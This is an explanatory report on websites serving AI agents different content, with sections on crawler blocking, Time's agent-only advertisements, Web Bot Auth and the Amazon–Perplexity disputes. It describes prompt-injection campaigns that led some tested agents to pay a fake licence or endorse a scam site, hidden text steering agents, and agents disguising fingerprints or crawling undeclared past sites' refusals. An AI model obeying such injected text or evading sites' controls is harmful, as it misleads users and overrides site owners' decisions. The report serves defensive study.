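In an earlier study, *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the 10,000 most popular sites of October 2024 with two Anthropic crawler names, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. They chose Anthropic because it did not then publish its crawlers' addresses. Sites therefore could not use addresses to detect an impostor, and a site that refused the test visitor would probably have refused the real crawler too. Both names were refused by 1,433 sites (14%).

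Two years later, 27.8% of sites refused ClaudeBot, but blocking may not have doubled. Liu and colleagues counted all 10,000 domains, including about 1,500 that they couldn't classify because the sites blocked their crawler under every name it used. Without those, their rate would be about 17%. Anthropic has also begun to publish its crawler's IP addresses, so some of the 2026 refusals may apply only to crawlers that falsely claim to be ClaudeBot.

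Blocking by Cloudflare's customers seems to have spread. Liu and colleagues could determine whether 1,875 popular sites behind Cloudflare had turned on its feature for blocking AI bots, and only 107 (5.7%) had.

### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't mention

A robots.txt file can set different rules for different visitors. An example from Liu and colleagues allows Googlebot to read everything, disallows the whole site for ChatGPT-User and GPTBot, and disallows a single folder for every other bot. The site owner needs a separate rule on the server or at the CDN to enforce any of these.

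In Chen and colleagues' survey, 7% of sites used robots.txt to ask on-demand fetchers to stay away, and 13% asked training crawlers to. These requests matched the sites' actual behaviour poorly:

- Of the sites that asked a fetcher to stay away, 62% served it anyway.
- Of the refusals of fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not ask them to stay away.

At these rates, roughly 70 of 1,000 sites would disallow a given fetcher in robots.txt, and about 27 of those would also block it. About 200 sites would block it in total, so more than 170 would do so without disallowing it in robots.txt.

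The test with Anthropic's fetcher suggests that sites in the 88% may welcome the real fetcher and reject only impostors. Robots.txt is addressed to the real ChatGPT-User or Claude-User, so a site with that policy has no reason to mention the fetcher there. Its refusal of an impostor is consistent with its robots.txt and doesn't show that it keeps its real policy secret.

The refusals that Liu and colleagues measured in 2024 are harder to explain this way, because sites had no published addresses they could use to recognise the real crawler. Only 35 of the 1,433 sites that refused Anthropic's crawler names (2%) also restricted them in robots.txt, so most were blocking the real crawler without announcing it.

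Part of the mismatch may also come from a change Cloudflare made. Until September 2026, Cloudflare maintained robots.txt entries for customers who wanted them, including a ban on GPTBot. HasData found these entries in archived files from 118 sites, but all of the sites had lost them by 16 September, the day after Cloudflare introduced new rules for AI bots. Of the 21 affected sites in HasData's live test, 16 still blocked or challenged GPTBot. Chen and colleagues ran their survey a month later. Because the deleted entries banned a training crawler, the change probably affected their figures for crawlers more than the 88% for fetchers.

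HasData also found that the number of sites refusing GPTBot without banning it in robots.txt rose from 115 in July to 178 in September. Most of the new blocking came from news publishers, and little of it from sites behind Cloudflare. Publishers served 54.2% of requests made under GPTBot's name in July and 47.2% in September, while the share of ordinary browser requests they served hardly changed.

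HasData's results for the 1,000 most popular sites are much milder than Chen and colleagues'. In September, 73.9% of these sites served a browser and 68.6% served GPTBot, a gap of about 5 points. The studies used different counting methods. HasData's sample includes domains that return no page to any visitor, and more than a quarter of its browser requests failed. If some of those failures came from strict sites that refused both the browser and the bot, the 5-point gap would understate how differently sites treat the two.

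Agents don't always obey robots.txt either. According to TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses content to AI firms, roughly 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed (PPC Land, 2026). This gives publishers a reason to block agents at the CDN instead of relying on robots.txt.

### Altered pages and text written for AI

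Most of the altered pages had nothing to do with AI. Sites often send a shorter or simpler page to anything that isn't a browser, and they did this about equally for AI names and the invented bot. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of sites sent prerendered pages to AI names, compared with 0.1% for the invented bot. Added text was also more common for AI names, by up to 0.7 percentage points. Alterations were most frequent among the 1,000 most popular sites, where large platforms keep separate versions of their pages for bots.

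The language model that sorted the agent-only passages picked out 177 sites. Chen and colleagues then read the candidates by hand and kept four that addressed AI systems. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and a third put an introduction for AI readers at the top of its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to visitors that identified themselves as AI, but left it out for browsers and Googlebot. The researchers link this to reports published earlier in 2026 about *Time*. Three of the four sites behaved the same way in both later rounds of visits.

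Anyone who looks at a page's code can see most text meant for AI systems. Of the 77 sites whose version for AI systems matched the researchers' list of typical phrases, 76 sent the same text to browsers, so a scanner that identified itself as Chrome would have found nearly all of it. But the list missed three of the four sites that the researchers identified by hand.

Sites also publish such text in files and formats meant for machines. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% had an llms.txt file. Nineteen sites addressed AI systems in the Markdown version of a page, which anyone can request, and three of them tried to steer the model. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports prompt injections in only a few of 584,107 llms.txt files.

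The August 2026 test of 300 sites with *content-parity* also found very little. Only one of the 281 pages scanned contained hidden text planted for machines. It was the home page of Firecrawl, which sells web-scraping tools, and the text invited AI agents to follow a set of introductory files. People couldn't see the text because it was in a transparent one-pixel element, but it was part of the site's ordinary HTML, so it wasn't cloaking.

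In that test, 9 of 239 sites (3.8%) served different content to signed requests. This rate is similar to Chen and colleagues' alteration rate, but it measures the effect of signing a request, not of using an AI vendor's name.

### Documented malicious cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a criminal site serving AI agents a harmful page that it withheld from people. Zychlinski and SPLX demonstrated the technique on sites they had built. Security companies have documented some criminals aiming hostile text at agents without cloaking it, and others cloaking pages for search engines.

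Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns of the first kind. In one, a site posed as documentation for a Python library. Its off-screen text and metadata contained a message for agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Human visitors also saw a request for the same payment. In the other, an imitation of a cryptocurrency service contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site.

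Zscaler tested both sites on agents it had built with 26 models. Four models paid for the false licence, and two judged the imitation site legitimate in at least one version of the test. The cryptocurrency address used in the first scam had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, so they may have come from earlier frauds. Zscaler does not report that either site showed different pages to different visitors.

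Criminals have used cloaking to manipulate search results for years and still do. Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026) examines code that an attacker had added to a hacked website. The code checked each visitor's User-Agent string and inserted gambling spam into the page only for search crawlers, so the site's owner saw nothing unusual.

Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* describes a script that checked both the visitor's user agent and whether its IP address fell within Google's real network ranges, including IPv6. A researcher who only changed their user agent to Googlebot's would have received the ordinary page. To target Claude-User or ChatGPT-User, an attacker would mainly need to replace Google's user agent and addresses with the ones Anthropic or OpenAI publishes.

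### Is malicious cloaking rare, or just hard to find?

One reading of the survey is that attackers have barely started to use cloaking against agents. The easiest way to cloak is to check a visitor's name. Chen and colleagues would have received most pages that did this, and they found none that attacked the reader. Attackers also have little need to cloak while hostile text in ordinary pages goes largely unnoticed. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of injected instructions in pages served to a general-purpose crawler, about 70% of them in parts of the HTML that browsers don't display.

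Alternatively, the survey may have looked for malicious cloaking on the wrong sites and with the wrong visitors. Most of its sites were among the most popular on the web, and their owners have reputations to protect. A scammer is more likely to use a new domain or a small business's hacked site, and few of those would appear in either sample.

The visitors also lacked the traits that a careful attacker would check. Only the test with Anthropic's fetcher sent requests from an AI vendor's address, and it was far too small to detect rare attacks. It covered 60 pages that had loaded normally for the imitation fetcher, and the real fetcher received 95% of them. Even if a close inspection had found nothing wrong on any of the 60, nearly 5% of pages could still be cloaked, at 95% confidence. The survey also used no browsing agents that clicked, scrolled and typed, so it would have missed sites that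 recognise agents by their behaviour.

The researchers could have missed some deception even in the pages they received. They read passages by hand when the text mentioned AI, advertised something or gave instructions. A false biography or an invented safety certificate does none of these. The program would have counted such a page as altered, but the researchers might not have checked whether its claims were true.

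The evidence indicates only that popular sites very rarely serve openly hostile text to visitors just because they identify themselves as AI agents. There is almost no evidence on whether cloaking that checks for an AI vendor's IP address is common or rare. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it is rare, because a user who gets a bad answer can't easily trace it to a cloaked page.

An AI vendor could learn much more by repeating the survey from its own IP addresses. Chen and colleagues visited the popular sites in about two hours on one 16-core machine.

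## Why do legitimate sites serve agents a different page?

Legitimate sites send AI visitors a separate page for three main reasons: to give models a version that takes less computation to read, to deliver advertising that only machines receive, and to waste the time of unwanted scrapers. None of these motives requires bad faith, but the practice can still do harm, because each kind of page can leave an agent's user with a different answer from the one they would have reached by reading the site themselves.

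### Copies that are cheaper to read

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computing time. A page's HTML contains menus, layout instructions and scripts as well as the article, and a model that reads the raw code processes all of it. A Markdown version keeps the headings, paragraphs and links, marks them with a few symbols, and drops nearly everything else.

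In February 2026 Cloudflare introduced a service, Markdown for Agents, that makes such copies automatically for site owners who switch it on. It works by content negotiation, an old feature of the web that lets visiting software ask for the format it prefers:

1. The agent includes "text/markdown" in its request's Accept header, which lists the formats it can use.
2. Cloudflare detects the preference and gets the ordinary HTML page from the site's own server.
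3. Cloudflare converts the page and sends the agent the Markdown.

The sample reply in Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* (2026) is 2,899 bytes long. One of its headers gives the page's estimated length, 725 tokens, which helps a developer judge how much of the model's limited working space the page will take up. Another gives the owner's permission to use the text for search, AI answers and training. A third, "vary: accept", is an instruction for caches (machines that keep copies of pages to speed up later visits) to store the Markdown and HTML versions separately. Without it, a person could receive a Markdown copy stored for an agent. According to PPC Land, serving Markdown instead of HTML reduces the number of tokens by 80%.

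With content negotiation, the visitor chooses the format, so a suspicious user can get the agent's copy by sending the same header, without imitating the agent's fetcher. The header is still a clue to who is visiting, because ordinary browsers don't ask for Markdown. A dishonest owner could write a different text for anyone who does.

Some sites put the Markdown copy at its own address instead. Roots' *Some SEO Plugins Claim Markdown for AI but Ignore the Accept Header* describes a WordPress plug-in, AIOSEO, that creates a Markdown copy when a visitor adds ".md" to a page's address. An agent that asks for Markdown at the normal address still gets HTML, with no pointer to the other copy, so it has to know to add ".md". People and agents get the same page at each address, so this isn't cloaking.

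An llms.txt file also has its own address. It usually lists a site's most useful pages with a short description of each, so a model can find relevant information without reading the whole site.

Prerendering helps visitors that can't run a page's scripts. Chen and colleagues note that these include the major AI vendors' crawlers. Google has long accepted prerendering for its own crawler if the content is similar to what people see. However, it calls the method a workaround and recommends sending everyone a page that is already complete. A prerendered copy can also go out of date. If a shop changes a price and forgets to refresh the copy, the agent will quote the old price, though no one meant to mislead it.

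Search companies have criticized separate copies for machines. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's John Mueller called Markdown for AI bots "a stupid idea" and questioned whether bots can parse its links properly. Briefly's *Google & Bing Call Markdown Files Messy & Causes More Crawl Load* attributes a similar objection to Google and Microsoft's Bing, and includes a warning that the copies may stop matching what users see.

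Converting a page to Markdown can also change its substance. Markdown copies may lose links to related products and customer reviews supplied by other companies, according to Briefly's *AI Bots Don't Need Markdown Pages*. On a hotel's website, the reviews may be the only place a reader would learn that the rooms are noisy.

### How *Time* sells advertisements to AI agents

*Time* magazine has gone further than any other well-known publisher. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that *Time* and Reuters were blocking all AI bots except those they had approved. That month, *Time* also began working with Mobian, an advertising-technology company, to convert its pages to Markdown. On 28 July it started placing advertisements in the Markdown copies, which it serves to roughly 70 approved AI agents, according to *What TIME learned from a month of selling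 ads to bots* (The Media Copilot, 2026). The first advertisers were Ally Bank, an online-only bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association.

For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026), the software developer Vincent Schmalbach repeatedly requested one TIME health article from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent string. Lane ran similar tests on other pages. The table combines their results.

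| Declared name | What *Time* returned |
|---|---|
| Chrome or Safari | The ordinary HTML page, 303,235 bytes for Chrome |
| Googlebot | The same HTML page |
| ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or OAI-SearchBot | A Markdown copy, 13,409 bytes |
| GPTBot or ChatGPT-User | An error in Schmalbach's test, but Markdown when Lane used a Python program |
| Common Crawl's or Meta's crawler | An error in Lane's test |

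The Markdown copy was about one twenty-third the size of the page sent to Chrome. Much of that difference is layout and scripts, so agents didn't necessarily lose most of the article. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that the technology news site The Register replicated Schmalbach's findings.

That health article had no advertisements, but Schmalbach found some on pages that list articles, such as *Time*'s collection of the best inventions of 2025. There, ClaudeBot received questions and answers about Ally Bank, labeled as sponsored content, including one about which banks offer early direct deposit. The HTML copies of the pages he checked didn't mention Ally.

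Lane found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages he requested, placed between the headline and the article. They made up 41 to 70% of the text on those pages, measured in bytes. The Ally advertisement also included tables of facts with a column for sources, and a second copy of the questions in a format designed for machines. Every request produced a new identification number, which let Mobian count each fetch as a separate showing. Links to Ally's website carried the same number, so Mobian could match a later click to the original fetch.

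*Time*'s server chooses the format based on the visitor's identity. Lane couldn't get the Markdown copy by requesting it through the Accept header or adding ".md" to addresses, and found no link to it in the HTML. The server also doesn't follow *Time*'s llms.txt file, which allows four companies' bots and excludes the rest, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's bots still receive the Markdown and the advertisements.

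### The publisher's case

*Time* gives two reasons for serving agents a different page in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. Pages that are easier to read may be more likely to appear in AI answers, and ads earn some money from a growing audience of bots. Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, says the site gets more visits from bots than from people on most days. Bots don't look at ordinary display ads, and people satisfied with a chatbot's answer may never visit the page.

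Other publishers face the same problem with fewer alternatives. Choy Travers, co-founder of Oasy, which sells a similar service, says in The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026) that licensing deals with AI companies will probably leave out more than 90% of publishers. The Media Copilot uses Oasy on its own site.

Advertisers also care how language models understand their brands. The head of marketing at Ally, a bank, spends as much time on this as on television commercials, according to Fortune. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, argues that models give worse answers when they get facts about brands wrong, and that the advertisements supply current information that models can ignore. Mobian drafts each advertisement from the brand's instructions, and the client approves it before publication.

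Goodhart also told Digiday that influencing ChatGPT potentially means influencing all of it, which is much harder to believe. A page that a chatbot retrieves for one question affects that answer. It could reach other users through a search index or future training, but it would compete there with everything else written about the bank.

Howard's evidence that AI companies keep what they read is indirect. For some articles, *Time* sees more visits from AI products than citations, and he concludes that the models must have stored the text. But the citation count may be incomplete, because no publisher can see every answer a chatbot gives. It is plausible that a search index stored the text, since Seiden and colleagues found chatbots repeating text from pages that had disappeared, but that would not mean the model itself had permanently stored it.

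Neither *Time* nor Mobian has published results showing how much the advertisements change answers. Even so, by late October *Time* had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands, and several were preparing campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information.

### The critics' case

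Perplexity, which licenses *Time*'s journalism, objected within two weeks. It told the trade publication Digiday that it had blocked the ads from influencing its answers, and that publishers using "deceptive advertising like markdown ads" risked a lower trust score in its search index. It didn't define "deceptive". Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'* concludes that Perplexity objects to the practice itself, whether or not the ads are labeled.

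Howard answers that the format is the most transparent way to present the information to a crawler. *Time* showed Perplexity the Markdown and HTML copies side by side and has not changed its position. His argument has some merit as far as the crawler is concerned, because the advertisement names its sponsor, which no rule required, and hidden markers in the code show where it starts and ends. An AI company can therefore remove the advertisement cleanly, which is harder with promotional claims written into an article.

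However, the label may not reach the person who gets the answer. Retrieval systems often split a page into chunks and give the model only those that seem relevant. If a system split a 20-kilobyte advertisement into ten equal chunks, only the first would include the label at the top. The other nine would contain the bank's claims with *Time*'s web address attached. Some wording would still reveal the source, such as a sentence beginning "Ally describes itself as", but a table of plain facts would not.

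Oasy tries to prevent this by keeping each advertisement and its label in a single chunk. That should help with retrieval, but the model can still drop the label when it writes its answer. Travers thinks the AI company is responsible in that case. This is partly reasonable, because a publisher can't control the final wording. But the publisher knows before selling the advertisement that the label may disappear.

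The business also has an incentive to label advertisements less clearly. A clear label makes it easier for an AI company to discard the advertisement, as Perplexity did. An advertiser who pays to influence answers would get more for its money if the model couldn't tell the advertisement from the journalism.

### Decoys for unwanted scrapers

Some site owners serve bots a separate page because asking them not to crawl hasn't worked. Digiday's *Inside The Atlantic's AI bot blocking strategy* reports that one AI crawler tried to recrawl *The Atlantic*'s site 564,000 times in seven days, nearly once a second, and that *The Atlantic* blocked it. In October 2026 Google and Bing said they would honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule*), but robots.txt can't stop crawlers that ignore it.

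Blocking a scraper alerts its operator, who can then try another disguise. To avoid this, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025, which leads suspected scrapers into a maze of AI-written pages. Cloudflare hides the links to the maze from people and serves them only to visitors it already suspects. The pages contain true but irrelevant scientific material, so that a crawler wastes its effort without collecting falsehoods. The maze also helps Cloudflare identify bots, since a visitor that follows several of these links in a row is almost certainly a bot. Cloudflare did not announce any measurement of how much scraping the maze prevents.

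*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, presented at USENIX Security 2025, describes defences against a more dangerous visitor, an AI agent trying to break into a computer system. The defender uses indirect prompt injection, planting text where the agent is likely to read it. Some of the text makes valuable information harder for the agent to recognise, some is bait that exposes the agent when it responds, and some leads it into dead ends.

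*WebCloak*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, presents a defence against scrapers that use language models to find content. The defence scrambles the structure of a page's code and restores the visible content in the visitor's browser. It also adds misleading clues to the code, where people don't see them. In the paper's tests, leading scrapers recovered 88.7% of the targeted content without the defence and none with it. A site can send the scrambled page to every visitor, so it doesn't need to recognise agents or, despite WebCloak's name, use dynamic cloaking.

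These defences can't detect a visitor's purpose. A scraper copying a shop's whole catalogue may read a page in the same way as an agent comparing two products for a customer, and WebCloak would obstruct both. AI Labyrinth depends on Cloudflare suspecting the right visitors, and a user's agent that entered the maze by mistake would spend its time reading irrelevant text. An error message would serve that user better because the agent could report it.

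### Which separate pages are deceptive?

Google's spam policy defines cloaking as showing users and search engines different content "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". One of its examples is adding text to a page only when the visitor is a search engine. *Time*'s advertisements would resemble that example if *Time* served them to Googlebot, but it serves Googlebot the page that people see. Lane presumes this is because Google has long punished cloaking.

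The policy protects Google's search results and doesn't govern what other companies' chatbots read. OpenAI's response to the question of disclosure has so far been to link to its sources, as Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, observes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule against separate pages for their fetchers. That leaves each publisher to decide what is acceptable, and the obvious criteria give different verdicts on the same page:

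| Practice | Same substance as the person's page? | Label for the agent? | Can the user get the agent's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown on request | Mostly | The reply states its format | Yes, by asking for Markdown |
| Prerendering | Yes, if the copy is current | No | Not easily, but the text is on the screen |
| *Time*'s advertisements | No | Yes | Only by imitating an approved bot |
| AI Labyrinth | No | No | Only by being taken for a scraper |
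| SPLX's inflated résumé | No | No | Only by imitating an AI visitor |

The most natural requirement is that the two copies match in substance, though not in wording, since every Markdown copy would fail that test. A more useful criterion is whether the copies would lead a reader to materially different conclusions, which Chen and colleagues tested by having models answer questions from both. By that standard, an honest conversion that drops a hotel's bad reviews can do more damage than a labelled paragraph about a bank.

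Disclosure labels matter less if the user already relies on the AI to judge sources. Pachal compares an AI system to a hired researcher, who is expected to consider a brochure's commercial purpose but not to pass every brochure to the client. He also cites a study in which 86% of AI answers about products used at least one page with a commercial disclosure. If chatbots repeated every disclosure, most shopping answers would carry a warning, and people would probably stop noticing it.

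The comparison works well for an ordinary page that earns commission on sales, because a client who doubts the researcher can open the page and read the disclosure. With *Time*'s advertisements, a client who follows the citation finds a page that never mentions the bank. Few people would check anyway. Pachal cites a Pew study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on just 1% of visits. Still, a single reader who checks can expose a false claim if it appears on the page that people see.

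Regulators may require more disclosure. *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union's proposals of November 2026 address the disclosure of paid recommendations by AI, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover. Such rules might not reach *Time*'s advertisers, because they pay a publisher rather than the company whose chatbot makes the recommendation.

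Intent is the hardest criterion to judge from outside. Lane thinks the advertisements' source column exists to make a brand's claims look like cited facts, but Goodhart describes the same format as a straightforward way to supply information, and the page fits both descriptions. The criterion is still needed, because AI Labyrinth and the inflated résumé have almost the same answers in the table but different targets. Cloudflare wants to waste the time of a crawler that ignored a request to stay out, while the résumé is meant to mislead a recruiter who relies on the agent.

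It is easier to check whether the user could find out, and a publisher could meet this test without giving up the revenue. *Time* could link from each HTML page to its Markdown copy and state that AI visitors receive sponsored text. A reader, competitor or regulator who saw a surprising answer about a bank could then see where it came from. *Time* would still be paid to influence what agents tell people, and some readers would object to that, but they would know about it. Site owners who use decoys would make them useless by revealing them, but they can still announce that the site uses decoys and keep them away from fetchers that identify themselves and obey the site's rules.

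## Should agents blend in, prove who they are, or compare two copies?

A cloaking site can send agents a different page only if it recognises them, so one defence is to make them hard to recognise. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing web requests, instead lets an agent prove who operates it. An agent's maker can also fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and compare the copies. An agent that proves its identity can't also blend in, and the second fetch is useful only if the site takes it for a person's visit.

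### The case for blending in

Zychlinski recommends that agents randomise their fingerprints. An agent would vary its User-Agent string, screen resolution and browser properties between visits to resemble the many different computers that people use. Zychlinski's server sends the harmless page to any visitor it doesn't identify as an agent, so an agent that blended in would get the same page as a person.

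Blending in would protect the user from false facts and missing text as well as malicious instructions, without the agent having to detect any of them. An attacker could respond by showing the cloaked page to more visitors who might be agents, but some of them would be people, who might report it.

Agents that blend in also get into more sites. Some sites refused a simple fetching program when it used AI names. Chen and colleagues calculated that 61% of those refusals from a university network, and 69% from a home connection, would disappear if the program called itself Chrome.

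A statistical model separates the effect of the declared name from that of the software. Declaring an AI agent's name raised the chance of refusal by 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the name, while declaring an invented bot name raised it by 3.0 points. Using the simple program instead of a full browser added 3.3 points on average.

Chen and colleagues write that agents lose access when they identify themselves honestly, and that better verification should restore it. They don't advise agents to impersonate browsers. Vendors lose less access if sites can check their IP addresses, since Anthropic's real fetcher received most of the pages that sites had refused to its imitator. Makers of open-source agents usually have no published addresses, so they gain the most from identifying their agents as Chrome.

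### Why blending in is difficult

An agent that picks its operating system, time zone and fonts separately at random may end up with a combination that no real computer has, which makes it easier to spot. Skyvern's mismatched time zone was a small example. Copying a complete set of traits from a real computer would work better, but the agent's encryption handshake and network address would still have to match those traits.

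Behaviour is harder to disguise, because an agent's typing and pointer movements can identify it even in an ordinary browser. An agent built to imitate people fooled one published classifier, but a site can retrain its classifier once it has recordings of the new behaviour. On-demand fetchers avoid this problem because they don't type or scroll, but they connect from data centres. They would need a real browser and home internet connections to pass for people.

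A recent case suggests that an agent can't blend in just by leaving out its name. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its shop (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but evidently could still recognise it, because people who sent Muse to the shop got a message about an "unauthorized AI agent". A site that can recognise an agent well enough to block it could also send it a different page.

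### What sites lose when agents blend in

Website owners have legitimate reasons to know which visitors are automated. *FP-Agent* lists security, access control, traffic statistics, server capacity and charging bots per page. Criminals also use automated browsers to try stolen passwords or buy up scarce goods. If honest agents look exactly like people, a site can't admit them while keeping the criminals' browsers out, and it may show everyone more CAPTCHAs.

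Some site owners don't want agents. Amazon, quoted by Constantin, says shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It compares them with food-delivery apps, which need a restaurant's cooperation. Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal, says an agent inherits the permissions of the user it works for. On that view, a shop that serves a customer has no separate right to turn away the customer's software.

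Cloaking gives Perplexity's side an argument for hiding agents that has little to do with access. A shop that knows an agent is visiting can refuse it, but it can also hide the cheaper products, and the customer would never find out. Amazon's side can answer that most sites don't do this, and that hiding every agent from every site is a drastic response to the few that might.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

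In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' rules. Cloudflare had set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, and had used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity's chatbot about these sites, the chatbot described their contents.

Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, it received requests from a client that identified as Chrome on a Mac and used changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this client, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

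Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling, because the program acts for that user and only when asked.

The point about BrowserBase, if correct, greatly reduces the scale of the problem. But it doesn't explain how the chatbot knew what was on the new domains, and a site's owner would object to an undeclared visit whether Perplexity ran the browser or rented it. The argument about users is stronger, and OpenAI and Google make a similar one when they exempt user-triggered visits from robots.txt. Both companies name their fetchers, though, so a site can still block them. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells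 tools for blocking bots and charging them.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began with a request that Perplexity's agent identify itself. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that before Perplexity released the Comet browser, Amazon had told it that its AI products weren't authorised to use the shop. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf, accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently".

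Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the technical facts on which the court based its decision. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's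 computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

The same reasoning might not protect an agent that runs in the cloud. The court left open the possibility that a company is responsible for access when its own servers contact the website directly, as an on-demand fetcher's do. It also left open claims under other kinds of law, including contract law. It ruled only on the temporary order, not on the final outcome.

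Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In the latest reported step, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. For now, the hacking laws look weak against a local agent that hides its identity, but no court has decided that sites must accept such agents or that agents may break a site's terms.

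### How Web Bot Auth proves identity

A User-Agent string is easy to copy, and an address range helps only a company that controls one. Web Bot Auth replaces both with a digital signature. It applies HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An agent and a site use it as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
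2. For each visit, the agent's software selects the parts of the request to sign. These include the name of the site it is visiting and a header called Signature-Agent, which says where to find the operator's directory.
3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a label showing that the signature is for Web Bot Auth.
4. It signs all this with the private key. One new header, Signature-Input, lists what the software signed, and another, Signature, contains the signature itself.
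5. The site, or the CDN in front of it, gets the public key from the operator's directory or from a stored copy. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
6. The site then decides whether it wants visits from that operator.

An impostor can copy the headers but can't make a valid signature for a new request without the private key. A signature copied from an old request soon expires, and it won't work on another site because the signed text contains the first site's name.

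A signed request can come from any network address, so an open-source project or a small company could prove its identity without owning an address range. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests mainly for this reason.

When an agent runs on a user's own computer, the operator has to decide where to keep the private key. If every copy of the software contained the same key, someone could extract it and impersonate every copy. The operator could instead sign each request on its own servers, but it would then learn which sites the agent visits. Each installation could also have its own key, but if that key never changed, sites could use it to track the user.

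### The draft standard and its adoption

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Chen and colleagues cite the September 2026 version by Thibault Meunier and Sandor Major, the first in its series from the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group. The underlying signature standard is finished, but the working group can still change how agents and sites should use it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests by August 2025, and Cloudflare's hosted browser signs its requests too. Cloudflare checks signatures for its customers, and *FP-Agent* notes that other bot-detection companies have begun to implement the scheme. Amazon's cloud business has added it to its web firewall and to the browser it hosts for agents, while another part of Amazon is in court over an agent that doesn't identify itself.

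There appears to be no published count of how many agents sign their requests or how many sites check the signatures. There is also little direct evidence that signing gets an agent into more sites. Signing made little difference in the *content-parity* test. Chen and colleagues, who couldn't sign requests as a vendor, list a test with signed requests as future work.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the operator is trustworthy. A scammer can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Sites will therefore need lists of operators they trust, and many will probably let their CDN maintain them. A new agent with a valid signature could still be missing from those lists.

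### What a signature tells a malicious site

Signatures solve the problem of impostors. A site that refuses visitors falsely claiming to be Claude-User could use signatures to admit the real one with confidence. But they don't help an agent that a site wants to keep out. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify its agent so that Amazon could block it, and a signature would have made the block more reliable.

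Signatures can also help an attacker. A valid signature confirms that the visitor is a real agent and identifies the company that operates it, and a malicious site can check it as easily as an honest site can. The malicious site can then send the cloaked page only to visitors with a valid signature and the harmless page to everyone else, including a researcher who copies the agent's name and browser traits.

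How much a signature helps the attacker depends on the agent. ChatGPT-User already declares its name and connects from published addresses, so a signature would give the attacker almost no new information. A local browsing agent that now looks much like its user would lose a lot of protection, because the site could recognise it on the first request without observing its behaviour.

Vendors could reduce the problem by signing test visits with the same key they use for users' visits. If a vendor let independent auditors send requests through its signing service, a cloaking site couldn't tell an audit from a user's visit by the signature alone. The audits would be more convincing if someone outside the company chose the sites and published the findings.

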